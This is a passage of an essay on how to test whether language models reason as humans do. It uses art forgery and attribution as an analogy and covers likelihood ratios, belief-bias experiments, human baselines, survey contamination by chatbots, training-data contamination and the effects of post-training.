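McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that if researchers had a computational model of a mind, another program could automatically convert it into a lookup table that gave the same replies. McDermott thinks anyone who credits the original with mental states should credit the table too, since it is only an optimised version. Even if this is right, the table would not carry out the original's steps. In McDermott's example, Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table has to store a time for each character it prints. The original's delay results from dividing, whereas the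 table's is another stored output, which is the kind of evidence Pylyshyn warned about.

### Why prediction might favour human procedures

A better case for the inference starts from how models learn. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) credits the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever with the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it. Those processes often include somebody's reasoning. A network that represents the reasoning should predict what comes next better than one that records only which words tend to occur together.

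When an error is systematic, the most efficient way for a network to predict it may well be to reproduce the process behind it. For example, some children forget to carry when they add, and write that 27 and 15 make 32. A network trained to predict children's answers could memorise wrong answers of this kind, but that would use a lot of its capacity and wouldn't help with new sums. It could instead learn to add in columns and sometimes drop the carry. This short procedure predicts both the right answers and the typical wrong ones, including for sums that weren't in its training data.

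This gives a reason to expect the human procedure in particular, which matching outputs alone do not. The reason applies only to the extent that the human procedure is also the easy one for a network. People add in columns partly because they can hold only a few digits in mind and have paper to write on. A network performs huge numbers of small operations in parallel and has different bottlenecks, so it might more easily learn a method that a child would find awkward.

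*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes research by the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the position in the line as points on helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. A typist who sees the margin approaching does nothing like this, at least in any steps the typist could describe.

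*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses the line-break study to argue that a training objective doesn't tell us what the trained system's thoughts are like. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. The essay also claims that a model's processing looks like ordinary thinking above the level of helices, much as a person's does above the level of neurons. That may be true of some tasks, but the line-break study doesn't provide evidence for it.

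### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from the same idea about prediction, arguing that predicting a text can be a different problem from writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list picked two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A system that predicts the line from left to right gets the product first and has to factorise it, which can be extremely hard.

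Yudkowsky adds that people often spend hours on a piece of text, while a network has a fixed number of layers in which to predict each token. He compares the network to an actress who knows you so well that she can guess which mistakes you will make and act them out, without having to be as error-prone as you are. Predicting people is a different task from being a person, and he thinks it is harder, so he would be surprised if models ended up thinking as humans do.

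The list of primes shows that the two tasks differ, but it is weaker evidence about what a network learns. No network will learn to factorise very large numbers from such a list, so the list does little to shape its procedures. Those are shaped by text the network can get better at predicting, and much of that text may be like the children's homework. One reader commented under Yudkowsky's post that if the question is whether models think differently, it matters that the task is different, not that it is harder.

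The actress is a more useful example, though she doesn't straightforwardly support Yudkowsky. To act out your mistakes on sums that neither of you has seen, she has to know how your mistakes arise. If you drop carries, she must work out where the carries fall and then leave some out, so she goes through your procedure even if she does it to predict you.

Block imagined a robot that uses a complete description of your psychology to deduce what you would say. He suggested that its manipulation of descriptions might not count as thought, though Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far. An evaluator can leave that question aside, because a system that follows your procedure goes through the same steps whether or not this counts as thought.

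But when the actress does a sum of her own, she may use a quicker method and never drop a carry. Likewise, a model might follow human steps when asked to answer as a tired schoolchild would, and different steps when a user just wants the right answer. Evidence that the model's process matches a human's in one of these situations would not establish that it does in the other.

### What selection does to the evidence

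The essay *The flawed Turing test* argues that if a city's rat-tracking AI passed a Turing test, the result would be strong evidence of intelligence, because nobody designed the system to pass. The same result from a system designed to pass would be much weaker evidence. This argument also applies to evidence that a model shares human reasoning, and probability theory can make it precise.

Let S be the hypothesis that a model shares the human process, D the hypothesis that it uses a different one, and M the observation that its outputs match people's. Bayes' theorem gives

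P(S | M) / P(D | M) = [P(S) / P(D)] × [P(M | S) / P(M | D)].

The left-hand side is the odds of a shared process after seeing the match. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match if the process is shared divided by its probability if the process is different. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

The hypothetical figures below compare two systems that match human outputs equally well. In both cases, the evaluator initially sees a 20% chance that the system shares the human reasoning process.

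| System | P(match), shared process | P(match), different process | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a shared process afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained to match people | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 82% |
| Trained to match people | 0.95 | 0.9 | about 1.06 | 21% |

A system that was not trained to match people would seldom match them if it used a different process, so a match is evidence that it shares theirs. Imitation training adjusts a network until its outputs agree with people's, whether or not its process is human. This raises P(M | D), the probability of a match given a different process, from 0.05 to 0.9, so a match becomes very weak evidence of a shared process. Since P(M | S), the probability of a match given the same process, cannot exceed 1, the likelihood ratio P(M | S)/P(M | D) is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

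A failure to match is more informative here than a success. With the same figures, the trained system fails to match with probability 0.05 if it shares the process and 0.1 if it does not. A failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which lowers a 20% chance that the system shares the process to about 11%. Evaluators can learn more from where an imitation-trained model differs from people than from a high overall score.

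A ratio close to 1 isn't evidence that the process is different, and someone who had good reason to expect a shared process before the test still has that reason afterwards. The argument about children's homework is a reason to start with higher odds of a shared process, but it has to be judged on its own merits, because the match adds almost nothing to it.

Matching outputs can be stronger evidence of shared reasoning when the task is unfamiliar to the network. Training pushes a network's outputs towards people's on the kinds of input it covers. On other kinds of input, the output depends on the procedure the network has learned, and different procedures are more likely to produce different outputs. Similarly, the radioactivity of Van Meegeren's lead white was informative because he had not matched it to that of old paint.

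How much weight a match regains on an unfamiliar task depends on the alternatives to a shared human process. Suppose D covers two equally likely possibilities: a system that relies heavily on memorised answers, with a 0.1 chance of matching people on the task, and a system with a general but non-human procedure, with a 0.7 chance. The average is 0.4. If a system that shares the human process has a 0.9 chance, the ratio is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and a match raises the probability of a shared process from 20% to 36%. These figures are invented too, but they show that the improvement comes mainly from evidence against memorising, since the ratio would be 9 against memorising alone and only about 1.3 against the non-human procedure.

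Novelty alone makes a task good for detecting memorized answers but poor for detecting a general non-human procedure. To detect such a procedure, an evaluator has to find tasks on which that procedure and the human one would give different results. The tasks also have to be unfamiliar to the model, and a puzzle that the evaluator has just invented may closely resemble thousands in the training text.

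### Pictures that nobody can yet tell apart

In *Languages of Art* (1968), Nelson Goodman argued that there could be an aesthetic difference between an original painting and a copy even for a viewer who cannot currently tell them apart by looking. Allesøe (2018) sets out his reasons in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes*. Knowing that one picture is a copy is evidence that there may be a difference the viewer can learn to see. This knowledge also makes looking at the pictures now a form of training for seeing that difference, and it changes what the viewer looks for.

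Goodman used Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers to show that such learning happens. After the forgeries were exposed, scholars removed them from the set of pictures they used as the standard for Vermeer and grouped them separately. Goodman observed that even a layperson could now tell the two painters apart. Viewers could do this because they now had the right sets of examples to compare.

The practical lesson for evaluators is that when judges cannot distinguish a model's answers from people's today, the judges are part of the reason. They may do better after studying a large collection of answers whose origin they know. Allesøe objects that Goodman never explains why the resulting difference should count as aesthetic, since sorting pictures by author seems to be archival work. This is a real difficulty for a theory of art but not for evaluators, who want to sort answers by source.

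Goodman also considered a harder case, in which no one will ever be able to tell two pictures apart. Hopkins, in *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*, argues that Goodman's answer fails. Goodman had said that a present difference in how we see the pictures is relevant because it may lead us to tell them apart in future. If it never can, his reasoning suggests that there is no aesthetic difference, yet he refused to accept this. Hopkins proposes instead that the right way to see a picture reflects the facts about it, such as who painted it or whether it was original in its day. On this account, a ground-breaking picture differs aesthetically from its perfect double, even though nobody could tell them apart by eye. Hopkins admits that he has not proved that we can have all the experiences this account needs.

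Block similarly holds that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation and still differ in how they produce that behavior. If he is right, there is an answer to whether a model reasons as people do, even when tests of its outputs cannot settle it. Goodman limited his viewer to ordinary eyesight, excluding X-rays and chemical analysis, because he was asking about aesthetic experience. Someone evaluating a model does not have to limit the evidence to its outputs in the same way.

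### Where the comparison with forgery breaks down

Unlike forgery, imitation training involves no intent to deceive. But a procedure that produces matches without intent weakens the evidence as much as a forger does, because the likelihood ratio depends only on how probable a match is under each hypothesis. In practice, though, a forger will try to get round a new test, while a network does not change once its training has finished.

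Once we know that the forger Van Meegeren painted a picture, we know it isn't a Vermeer, and we only have to find out how he made it look like one. But knowing that a company trained a model on human text does not tell us that the model's procedure differs from a person's. Calling the model's reasoning "forged" would therefore assume the answer to the question under investigation.

Goodman's division between autographic and allographic arts, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), helps to explain why. In an autographic art such as painting, even the most exact duplicate is not the genuine work. Only the canvas that Raphael painted in 1505 is the *Madonna del Granduca*. Etching is also autographic. It allows many originals, but each must come from the artist's own plate. Music is allographic. An orchestra that plays the right notes from a modern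 printed score gives a genuine performance of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, even though Beethoven never touched the score.

Whether two systems share the same reasoning seems to depend on the process they use, not on how they acquired it. A model that did column addition with the same representations and steps as a child would be doing column addition, even though it had learned from billions of documents and the child from a teacher. Block takes the same view of his lookup-table machine. He says it would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence through a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing would be just as simple.

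Musicians can check a performance against a score. For Goodman, players who get a single note wrong have not, strictly speaking, performed the work, but the usual tempo markings leave them a good deal of freedom. Researchers have no agreed equivalent of a score for human reasoning that would show which features must match, as notes must, and which can vary, as tempo can. Two people who sort cards by insertion at different speeds are presumably reasoning in the same way. It is less clear whether someone who sees at a glance where each card goes is also reasoning that way.

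Goodman noticed this problem in connection with dance. He thought a good notation for movement would help psychologists decide whether a subject has repeated the same behaviour, and that formulating the criteria for this amounts to developing a notation. Criteria for the same reasoning would likewise have to specify the level of description and the steps that must agree.

Whether matching outputs are enough depends on what the evaluator cares about, as a story by Jorge Luis Borges illustrates. In it, Pierre Menard, a modern French author, sets out to write the text of *Don Quixote* word for word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman held that Menard had produced another instance of the same work, because in literature the work is the text. Similarly, if an evaluator cares only about the answer, weak equivalence is enough, meaning that the model's outputs match a person's.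 If the evaluator cares about the reasoning, the procedures must match too, and Menard's text doesn't show whether he thought as Cervantes did.

The date of the lead in the *Emmaus* was enough to show that Vermeer did not paint it. A record that a model learned from human answers to a particular test cannot show that the model reasons differently from us, but an evaluator can use it to judge whether a match on that test deserves a ratio nearer to 18 or to 1.

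## Setting the claim, the human baseline and the training history

The claim that a model reasons as people do is too vague to test until an evaluator specifies the model, the task, the people, and the level of description at which the model and the people should agree. The evaluator also needs to list other processes that could produce the same answers, with a prediction from each. All of this should be written down before collecting data, because afterwards it is easy to find some respect in which the answers look human.

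### Belief bias and its rival explanations

Suppose someone argues that all flowers have petals and all roses have petals, so all roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if roses were something else with petals. Many people still call the argument valid, as Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) explain in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*.

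A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Belief bias is people's tendency to accept a syllogism more often when they believe its conclusion. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants judged syllogisms with believable conclusions, such as "some addictive things are not cigarettes", and unbelievable ones, such as "some cigarettes are not addictive". They accepted 92% of the believable conclusions, whether or not they followed from the premises. They accepted 46% of the unbelievable conclusions that followed and 8% of those that did not.

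Mental-model theory, a leading explanation, holds that people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is true in it. If the conclusion is true there and they find it believable, they accept it. If it is true there but they find it unbelievable, they look for another situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, and this extra search catches many invalid arguments. Because the theory specifies representations and steps, it gives the evaluator a claim at Marr's algorithmic level, namely that a language model judging syllogisms also represents situations and searches for counterexamples mainly when the conclusion is implausible.

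A model could show the same bias for other reasons. It might ignore the premises and call an argument valid because the words in its conclusion often appear together in the training text. Or it might recall published test items along with the answers people gave. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists several studies in which models favoured plausible conclusions, and notes that researchers still understand little about the mechanisms.

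An evaluator can separate these explanations by changing the items. Using invented words ("all dremps have folts") removes any beliefs about the conclusion. Rearranging the terms can make a believable conclusion unbelievable while keeping the logical form. The evaluator can also put familiar words into syllogisms that nobody has published.

| Process in the model | Invented words | Reversed believability | New content |
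|---|---|---|---|
| Mental models, as in people | Still accepts more valid arguments than invalid ones | Accepts fewer arguments, with the larger fall for invalid ones | Bias remains |
| Word association | Accepts valid and invalid arguments equally often | Accepts fewer arguments, valid or not | Bias remains |
| Recall of published items | Has no stored answer, so does little better than guessing | Repeats the answer stored for the original version | Bias disappears |

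Testing with new content distinguishes recall from the use of mental models or word association. It can't distinguish the latter two from each other, but testing with invented words can. The predictions assume that a model uses only one process, whereas a real model might recall items that were in its training data and use word association for the rest.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave people and several models the same newly written syllogisms in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*. People and models both showed belief bias, so recall of published items cannot fully explain the models' bias. Chinchilla judged arguments mainly by their content and tended to call every argument with invented words valid, much as word association predicts. The larger version of PaLM 2 took more account of validity when the conclusion was unbelievable, as people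 did, and was fairly good at separating valid from invalid arguments with invented words. GPT-3.5 resembled people on arguments with real words, but resembled Chinchilla on those with invented words.

PaLM 2's results fit mental-model theory, but they would also fit any other procedure that uses both logical form and the plausibility of the conclusion. Showing that the model searches for counterexamples would require a further test.

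Lampinen and colleagues also suggest two origins for the bias. Models may copy the mistakes in human writing, or they may develop the same bias independently because most conclusions in their training text are believable. Neither explanation establishes which process the model uses, since a copied bias could work through word association or through something closer to what people do.

The claim has to be about a particular model, because belief bias varies widely between models. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found this bias in 12 of 14 models. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct was right 82% of the time when logic and belief agreed but only 35% when they conflicted. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 100% and 99%. Gemini's answers don't resemble those of the 1983 participants, though they may resemble a logician's.

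### The dispute about the human process

Psychologists also disagree about how belief affects people's judgments of validity. The 1983 figures seem to show that people reason better when they disbelieve a conclusion. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias*, argue instead that believable conclusions simply make people more willing to answer "valid".

For example, suppose each argument seems more or less strong to a person, and valid arguments seem stronger than invalid ones by one standard deviation on average. The person answers "valid" whenever an argument seems stronger than some threshold. With a low threshold, the person might accept 93% of valid arguments and 69% of invalid ones. With a higher threshold, the rates might be 69% and 31%. The gap between the two rates has grown from 24 to 38 percentage points, although the person is no better at telling valid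 arguments from invalid ones.

Trippas and colleagues used a statistical model of this kind to reanalyse 22 studies with 993 participants. On average, believability made no difference to how well people distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones. This conflicts with nearly all existing theories, including mental-model theory.

But people varied around the average. In one of the studies, 182 participants also took a three-question test of reflective thinking. A question of this type asks how long 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The answer is 100 days, though 5 is tempting. The 111 participants who got at least one question right separated valid from invalid arguments by 1.38 standard deviations when the conclusion was unbelievable, and by 0.91 when it was believable. For the 71 who got none right, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55.

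Trippas and colleagues suggest that the more analytic participants may reason as mental-model theory describes while the others do something else, though they call this pattern far from clear-cut. An evaluator should therefore also consider a shift in threshold as a possible process. A threshold shift predicts that a model will separate valid from invalid arguments with invented words, so success on that test would not favour mental models over a threshold shift. The evaluator would also have to check whether the model separates valid from invalid arguments better when the conclusions are unbelievable than when they are believable.

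### Choosing the people and the conditions

The "human" score on a task depends on whom the researchers tested. If we average the analytic and intuitive participants, weighted by group size, the separation is about 1.03 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.77 for believable ones. A model with these scores would match the average but neither group. Evaluators should choose participants who fit the claim and report results for distinct groups separately.

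They also need to know how often people agree with one another. If two randomly chosen participants give the same answer to 75% of the arguments, a model that agrees with a participant on 74% matches that participant almost as well as another person would. The same 74% would be a poor result if participants agreed with one another 95% of the time.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. It also asks what resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the model's. This information would also be useful for tests of reasoning.

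Differences in instructions can create an apparent difference in ability. Lappin describes a study of whether models could match verbs to their subjects in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." The models did worse than chance on the verb "holds", while people generally did better. But people in such studies had received instructions and the models had not. A later experimenter gave the smaller of two versions of Chinchilla two example sentences first, and it did at least as well as people.

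### Keeping AI out of the human answers

Researchers now recruit many participants online, where it is easy to ask a chatbot for help. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes participants who use AI for part of a task and others who leave an entire study to an AI agent. Some also change their behaviour because they suspect AI is involved, even when it isn't.

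In one of the group's pilot studies, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of the answers were obviously written by a model, though copying or pasting alone does not prove that a participant used AI. For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added several checks for bots. Fewer than 5% of participants failed any one check, but a few who appeared legitimate on these checks gave identical nonsensical answers.

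Estimates of how often AI answers online surveys differ widely. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study, which found that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a person had probably not written. The figure was about 16% for a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

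Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, funded the study with the lower estimates and supplied its detection tool. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the results because Prolific has not given them the tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings. Both studies still found large differences between platforms, so the choice of platform probably matters more than any overall estimate. Tests designed to catch AI agents may miss a person who asks a chatbot about one hard question.

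Even moderate use of AI by participants can distort a human baseline. Suppose people accept a certain invalid argument 70% of the time and a chatbot accepts it 10% of the time. If 30% of participants copy the chatbot's answer, the recorded rate falls to 52%, which makes people look more like the chatbot than they are. An evaluator who uses this baseline is then partly comparing one model with another.

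In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI agents on a survey. Different agents failed different checks, so no single check is enough. Written answers distinguished the agents from people better than timing or ratings did. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* rates text-heavy tasks as the most vulnerable and supervised or identity-checked studies as less vulnerable. It adds that researchers must specify which cognitive system they want to study. If the claim is about how people reason with their usual tools, a participant who consults a chatbot may belong in the baseline.

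The safest human baseline for a claim about unaided reasoning is probably a supervised group of people answering items that the evaluator has just written. Human data from before chatbots became common are free of chatbot answers, but they have had more time to get into the models' training text. New items avoid this problem but need new participants, who have to be supervised so that they don't use chatbots. Testing a supervised group costs more and limits the number of participants.

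### Looking for the test in the training data

Training data is contaminated when it includes the test items, the correct answers or reports of how people responded. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of contamination in 21 models, using four questionnaires on personality, values and similar traits. They gave each model a questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the item. They also removed a key word from each item and asked the model to supply it, and tested whether models could identify the trait an item measured, score each response and choose answers that would produce a particular score.

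The models supplied the missing word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. The models matched items to traits almost perfectly, averaging 0.94 out of 1. Their attempts to reproduce whole items averaged only 0.31 on a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. A short description of the trait, which reproduces no item, scored about the same (0.32), but GPT-5 scored 0.56.

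Some of these results are weak evidence of contamination, although Han and colleagues treat them all as evidence of it. Anyone who understands English can guess that an item about being talkative measures extraversion, and which answer would give a high score. Reproducing an unusual wording is better evidence because understanding English isn't enough to produce it. An evaluator could strengthen the missing-word test by adding newly written items whose missing words are equally easy to guess. If the model did much better on the published items, the likely reason would be that it had seen them in training.

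Evaluators can use new test items to avoid exact items from the training data. For the sentence-rating experiment with pictures that Lappin discusses, the researchers took sentences from online material that appeared after the models' training dates. But new items do not remove what a model has learned about the experiment in general. For example, psychology textbooks describe belief bias, and a model could apply that description to a new syllogism. The cognitive scientist Roman Feiman notes in The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* that it is difficult to ensure a model has encountered nothing similar in training.

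Researchers can at least search the training data of a fully open model, but developers of closed models do not usually allow this. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) described the leading models as "extremely opaque" in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scored developers on 100 indicators of openness. Some developers disclosed new information for the index, and practices may have changed since. Without access to the data, an evaluator can find signs that a test was in the training data but cannot prove that it wasn't, because a model may have learned from an item even if it fails to reproduce it on request.

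### When the records are forged

Art dealers also rely on provenance, the documented history of an object, but John Drewe showed that a fraudster can forge this too. In 1986 he answered an advertisement by the painter John Myatt, who offered "genuine fakes" for £150 (Bailey, 1999, *'The biggest contemporary art fraud of the century'*). Drewe probably sold about 200 of Myatt's pictures as the work of artists such as Alberto Giacometti and Ben Nicholson.

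Houghton (2003), who was head of the Tate's library and archive, writes in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance* that the pictures were poor forgeries in modern household paint. Drewe made up for this with false paperwork. He obtained copies of dealers' old stationery, typed invented sales onto them and photocopied the results, sometimes with an archive's stamp. He also put a photograph of a fake Giacometti into a Tate archive album of works handled by a London gallery in the 1950s. One Nicholson expert doubted a picture, but after seeing its paperwork he concluded that he must have been mistaken.

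The expert treated the documents as independent evidence about the picture, but the documents and the picture both came from Drewe. At the National Art Library, part of the V&A museum in London, Drewe replaced a 1950s exhibition catalogue with a version that listed three Giacomettis. The V&A's *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016) explains that the library had a second copy of the original, which Drewe did not know about and which listed only one Giacometti. The discrepancy gave investigators solid evidence of the fraud, and Drewe and Myatt received prison sentences in 1999.

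A developer who says that a test was not in the training data has an interest in the result. Even an honest developer can be wrong, because the test may have entered the data through a copy on another website. Evaluators therefore need evidence that the developer does not control. They could keep new test items offline until the test and leave a dated copy with someone else. If a model then reproduced the wording of an item that was supposed to be secret, they should treat this as possible evidence of a leak, even if the records show none.

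### What later training changes

A model's training history also includes post-training, which uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn a base model trained only to predict text into an assistant.

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They tested base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, scoring each by its average loss when predicting the participants' responses, so a lower score is better. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to assigning a probability of about 0.21 to the response a participant gave.

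Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues express the gap as an effect size, the difference between the average scores divided by their spread. It averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small, so these differences are slight.

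Among Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the gap widened from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models became better at predicting people. This might be because they learned more about human behaviour in general, but newer training data may also contain more of the published experiments.

Overconfidence in the model's preferred answer cannot fully explain why post-training worsened the scores. Overconfidence alone would not change how often that answer matched people's choices, but it matched them less often after post-training.

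The gap was largest for language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from text and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference in belief bias and similar biases between base models and those trained to follow instructions, although belief bias would be a natural example of this overwriting. However, they tested older models, and the gap was also very small in the older Qwen generations.

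Post-training affects writing as well as choices. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how base and post-trained models continue the same passages and reports that post-training makes the continuations less like human text.

Describing the participant to the model does little to make up for this. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality and education to the transcripts, the effect on predictions of that person's responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02. Training on human choices worked better. Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, improved by 0.28 on tasks outside its training set. Post-training can therefore make a model's outputs more human-like if it rewards human-like outputs.

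Centaur's better score is only weak evidence of human-like reasoning, as it would be for any model trained to match people. Similarly, a post-trained model's worse score doesn't show that it has lost a human reasoning procedure, since post-training may have changed only which answers it favours. But a result for a base model may not hold for the assistant that developers build from it, so evaluators have to test the version their claim is about.

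## Judging from surface traits: connoisseurs, style and human-like errors

Once evaluators have defined the claim, chosen the people for comparison and looked into the training history, they can examine the model's answers for signs of how it produced them. Connoisseurs do something similar when they attribute a painting by its appearance, and they have long argued about which visible traits are worth examining.

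### Ears, hands and fingernails

Giovanni Morelli published his method for attributing paintings in the 1870s, posing as a Russian scholar named Ivan Lermolieff. Ginzburg and Davin (1980), in *Morelli, Freud and Sherlock Holmes*, explain that he thought museums were full of misattributed pictures, since many were unsigned, damaged or painted over. He compared ear lobes, fingernails and the shapes of fingers and toes. He advised against relying on a painter's most obvious traits, such as the upturned eyes of Perugino's figures or the smiles of Leonardo's women, because copyists could imitate these most easily.

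The method produced some spectacular results. The Dresden gallery believed its sleeping Venus was a copy of a lost Titian, but Morelli recognised it as one of the few surviving works by Giorgione. He also made mistakes. D'Angelo (2017), in *Giovanni Morelli e l'estetica positivistica*, mentions a *Saint Sebastian* that Morelli attributed to Cosmè Tura despite Lorenzo Costa's signature. Scholars now tend to think Costa painted it.

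The historian Carlo Ginzburg gives the best-known explanation of why such small details count as evidence. A painter takes care over the main parts of a picture and follows the conventions of the time, but paints an ear lobe by habit, repeating a personal form almost without noticing. A copyist also pays little attention to the ear lobe, and so paints it by a different habit. Morelli compared these details to the favourite words and phrases that people use without meaning to.

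Ginzburg traces the idea back to Giulio Mancini, a seventeenth-century papal physician who wrote a guide for collectors. Mancini told them to look at curls of hair and at the folds and glints of drapery. A master paints these quickly and confidently, while a copyist has to reproduce each curl slowly, and the effort shows. This test relies on the copyist's lack of skill rather than, as Morelli's does, on inattention. It is therefore harder to evade, since a forger who knows about it must still learn to paint quickly and confidently, not just take more care over the ears.

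Wilhelm Bode, who directed the Berlin museums, called Morelli's method one-sided. He wanted connoisseurs to also consider colour, technique, inscriptions and chemical analysis. D'Angelo thinks Bode was right, but adds that Morelli did not follow his own method strictly. Morelli also used landscape, shadows and the grouping of figures, and he denied that he could recognise a master from an ear or a hand alone. He mentioned in only one place that painters produced the details involuntarily, and he considered the hand the most expressive part of the body after the face. Much of the theory about habit therefore comes from his later interpreters, who may still be right about why the method works when it does.

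Whatever the explanation, the method has two practical limits. A connoisseur can learn what a Botticelli ear looks like only from several pictures that are certainly by Botticelli, and from others showing that his contemporaries painted ears differently. A wrongly attributed picture spoils the comparison, as the fake Vermeers did. Forgers can also learn the cues, since Morelli's books included drawings of the ears and hands typical of each master.

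His advice is also less useful against a language model than against a human copyist. A copyist attends to some parts of a picture and neglects others, but the training loss gives every token the same weight. A network reduces its loss by learning to predict a writer's pet phrase or habitual misspelling, just as it does by learning to predict part of the writer's argument. So imitation training has no obvious equivalent of the neglected ear lobe. Models do have verbal habits of their own, especially after post-training, and these can help to show that a model wrote a text, but they are weak evidence of how the model arrived at its answer.

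### The dispute over two Van Eycks

Software can now compare far more details than Morelli could. In February 2026 the Swiss company Art Recognition announced that its AI system had found no sign of Jan van Eyck's hand in two fifteenth-century paintings of Saint Francis receiving the stigmata. One is in Philadelphia and the other, four times larger, is in Turin. The pair already puzzled scholars, and *Jan van Eyck*, a book about them, examines how two nearly identical pictures came to exist.

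In *AI on Van Eyck*, Busiakiewicz (2026) quotes the company's results as "91% negative" for the Philadelphia picture and "86% negative" for the Turin one. According to Paint and Painting's *AI challenges attribution of two Van Eyck panels*, the same process gave the *Arnolfini Portrait* in London, an undisputed Van Eyck, an 89% probability of being authentic.

According to Gallerix's *Artificial intelligence casts doubt on Jan van Eyck’s authorship*, the system cuts a high-resolution scan into a very large number of small fragments. One part detects local textures and another detects larger structures. The system compares traits such as the curvature of brushstrokes and the sharpness of edges with those in accepted works.

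Maximiliaan Martens, a Van Eyck specialist at Ghent University, objected that there is hardly any brushwork to compare. Artnet News' *Van Eyck Attribution Dispute Pits Art Historians Against A.I. Firm* quotes him as saying that even under a microscope, Van Eyck's "brushstrokes are barely visible". Van Eyck painted in thin, translucent layers that left an almost smooth surface. The system may instead be detecting other differences between the scans, such as varnish, cracks or retouching.

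Martens also asked whether the company had taken the condition of the paintings into account. Restorers have worked on both over nearly six centuries, so some of the paint in the scans may be theirs. The Philadelphia picture is on parchment glued to wood, which is unusual for Van Eyck, so its surface might look different from those of his other works even if he painted all of it.

His other main objection was that about 25 surviving paintings are too few to train on, even using every square centimetre. Cutting them into fragments does not really solve this, because a thousand fragments of one painting share the same support, varnish, restorers and photographer, and so are much less informative than a thousand from different paintings. According to Gallerix, Martens also complained that the company has published no peer-reviewed account of its method, which makes it hard for others to check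 these points.

Rembrandt is an easier case because there are more pictures. Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues (2026), in *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine*, report 95.8% accuracy on the pictures their system classified with high confidence. They tested it on 311 paintings attributed to Rembrandt and 1,014 by other artists, according to Pace (2026), in *Il quadro trovato in una soffitta nel Maine è davvero di Rembrandt?*. The system also marks the areas that most affected its result, so a specialist can see whether it relied on how a face was painted or on a patch of damage. But "accuracy" here means agreement with existing attributions, many of which depend on connoisseurs, and a system that learns from their judgements can repeat their mistakes.

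Some specialists found the Van Eyck scores plausible. Till-Holger Borchert, who directs a museum in Aachen, said they supported scholars who already thought that both pictures came from Van Eyck's workshop. The art historian Noah Charney had expected the Turin picture to pass, and suggested that both might derive from a lost original. Either could be right, but the scores don't distinguish an assistant's work from a later copy, or even from a heavily restored Van Eyck.

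### What "91% negative" means

Each score reflects only how a scan compares with the examples the system learned from, so the 91% is not the chance that Van Eyck did not paint the Philadelphia picture. If it were, the other score would mean an 11% chance that he did not paint the *Arnolfini Portrait*, which is signed and dated. Specialists are much more confident than that in the attribution because they have evidence besides the paint surface. If the examples included the *Arnolfini Portrait* itself, we can infer even less from its 89%.

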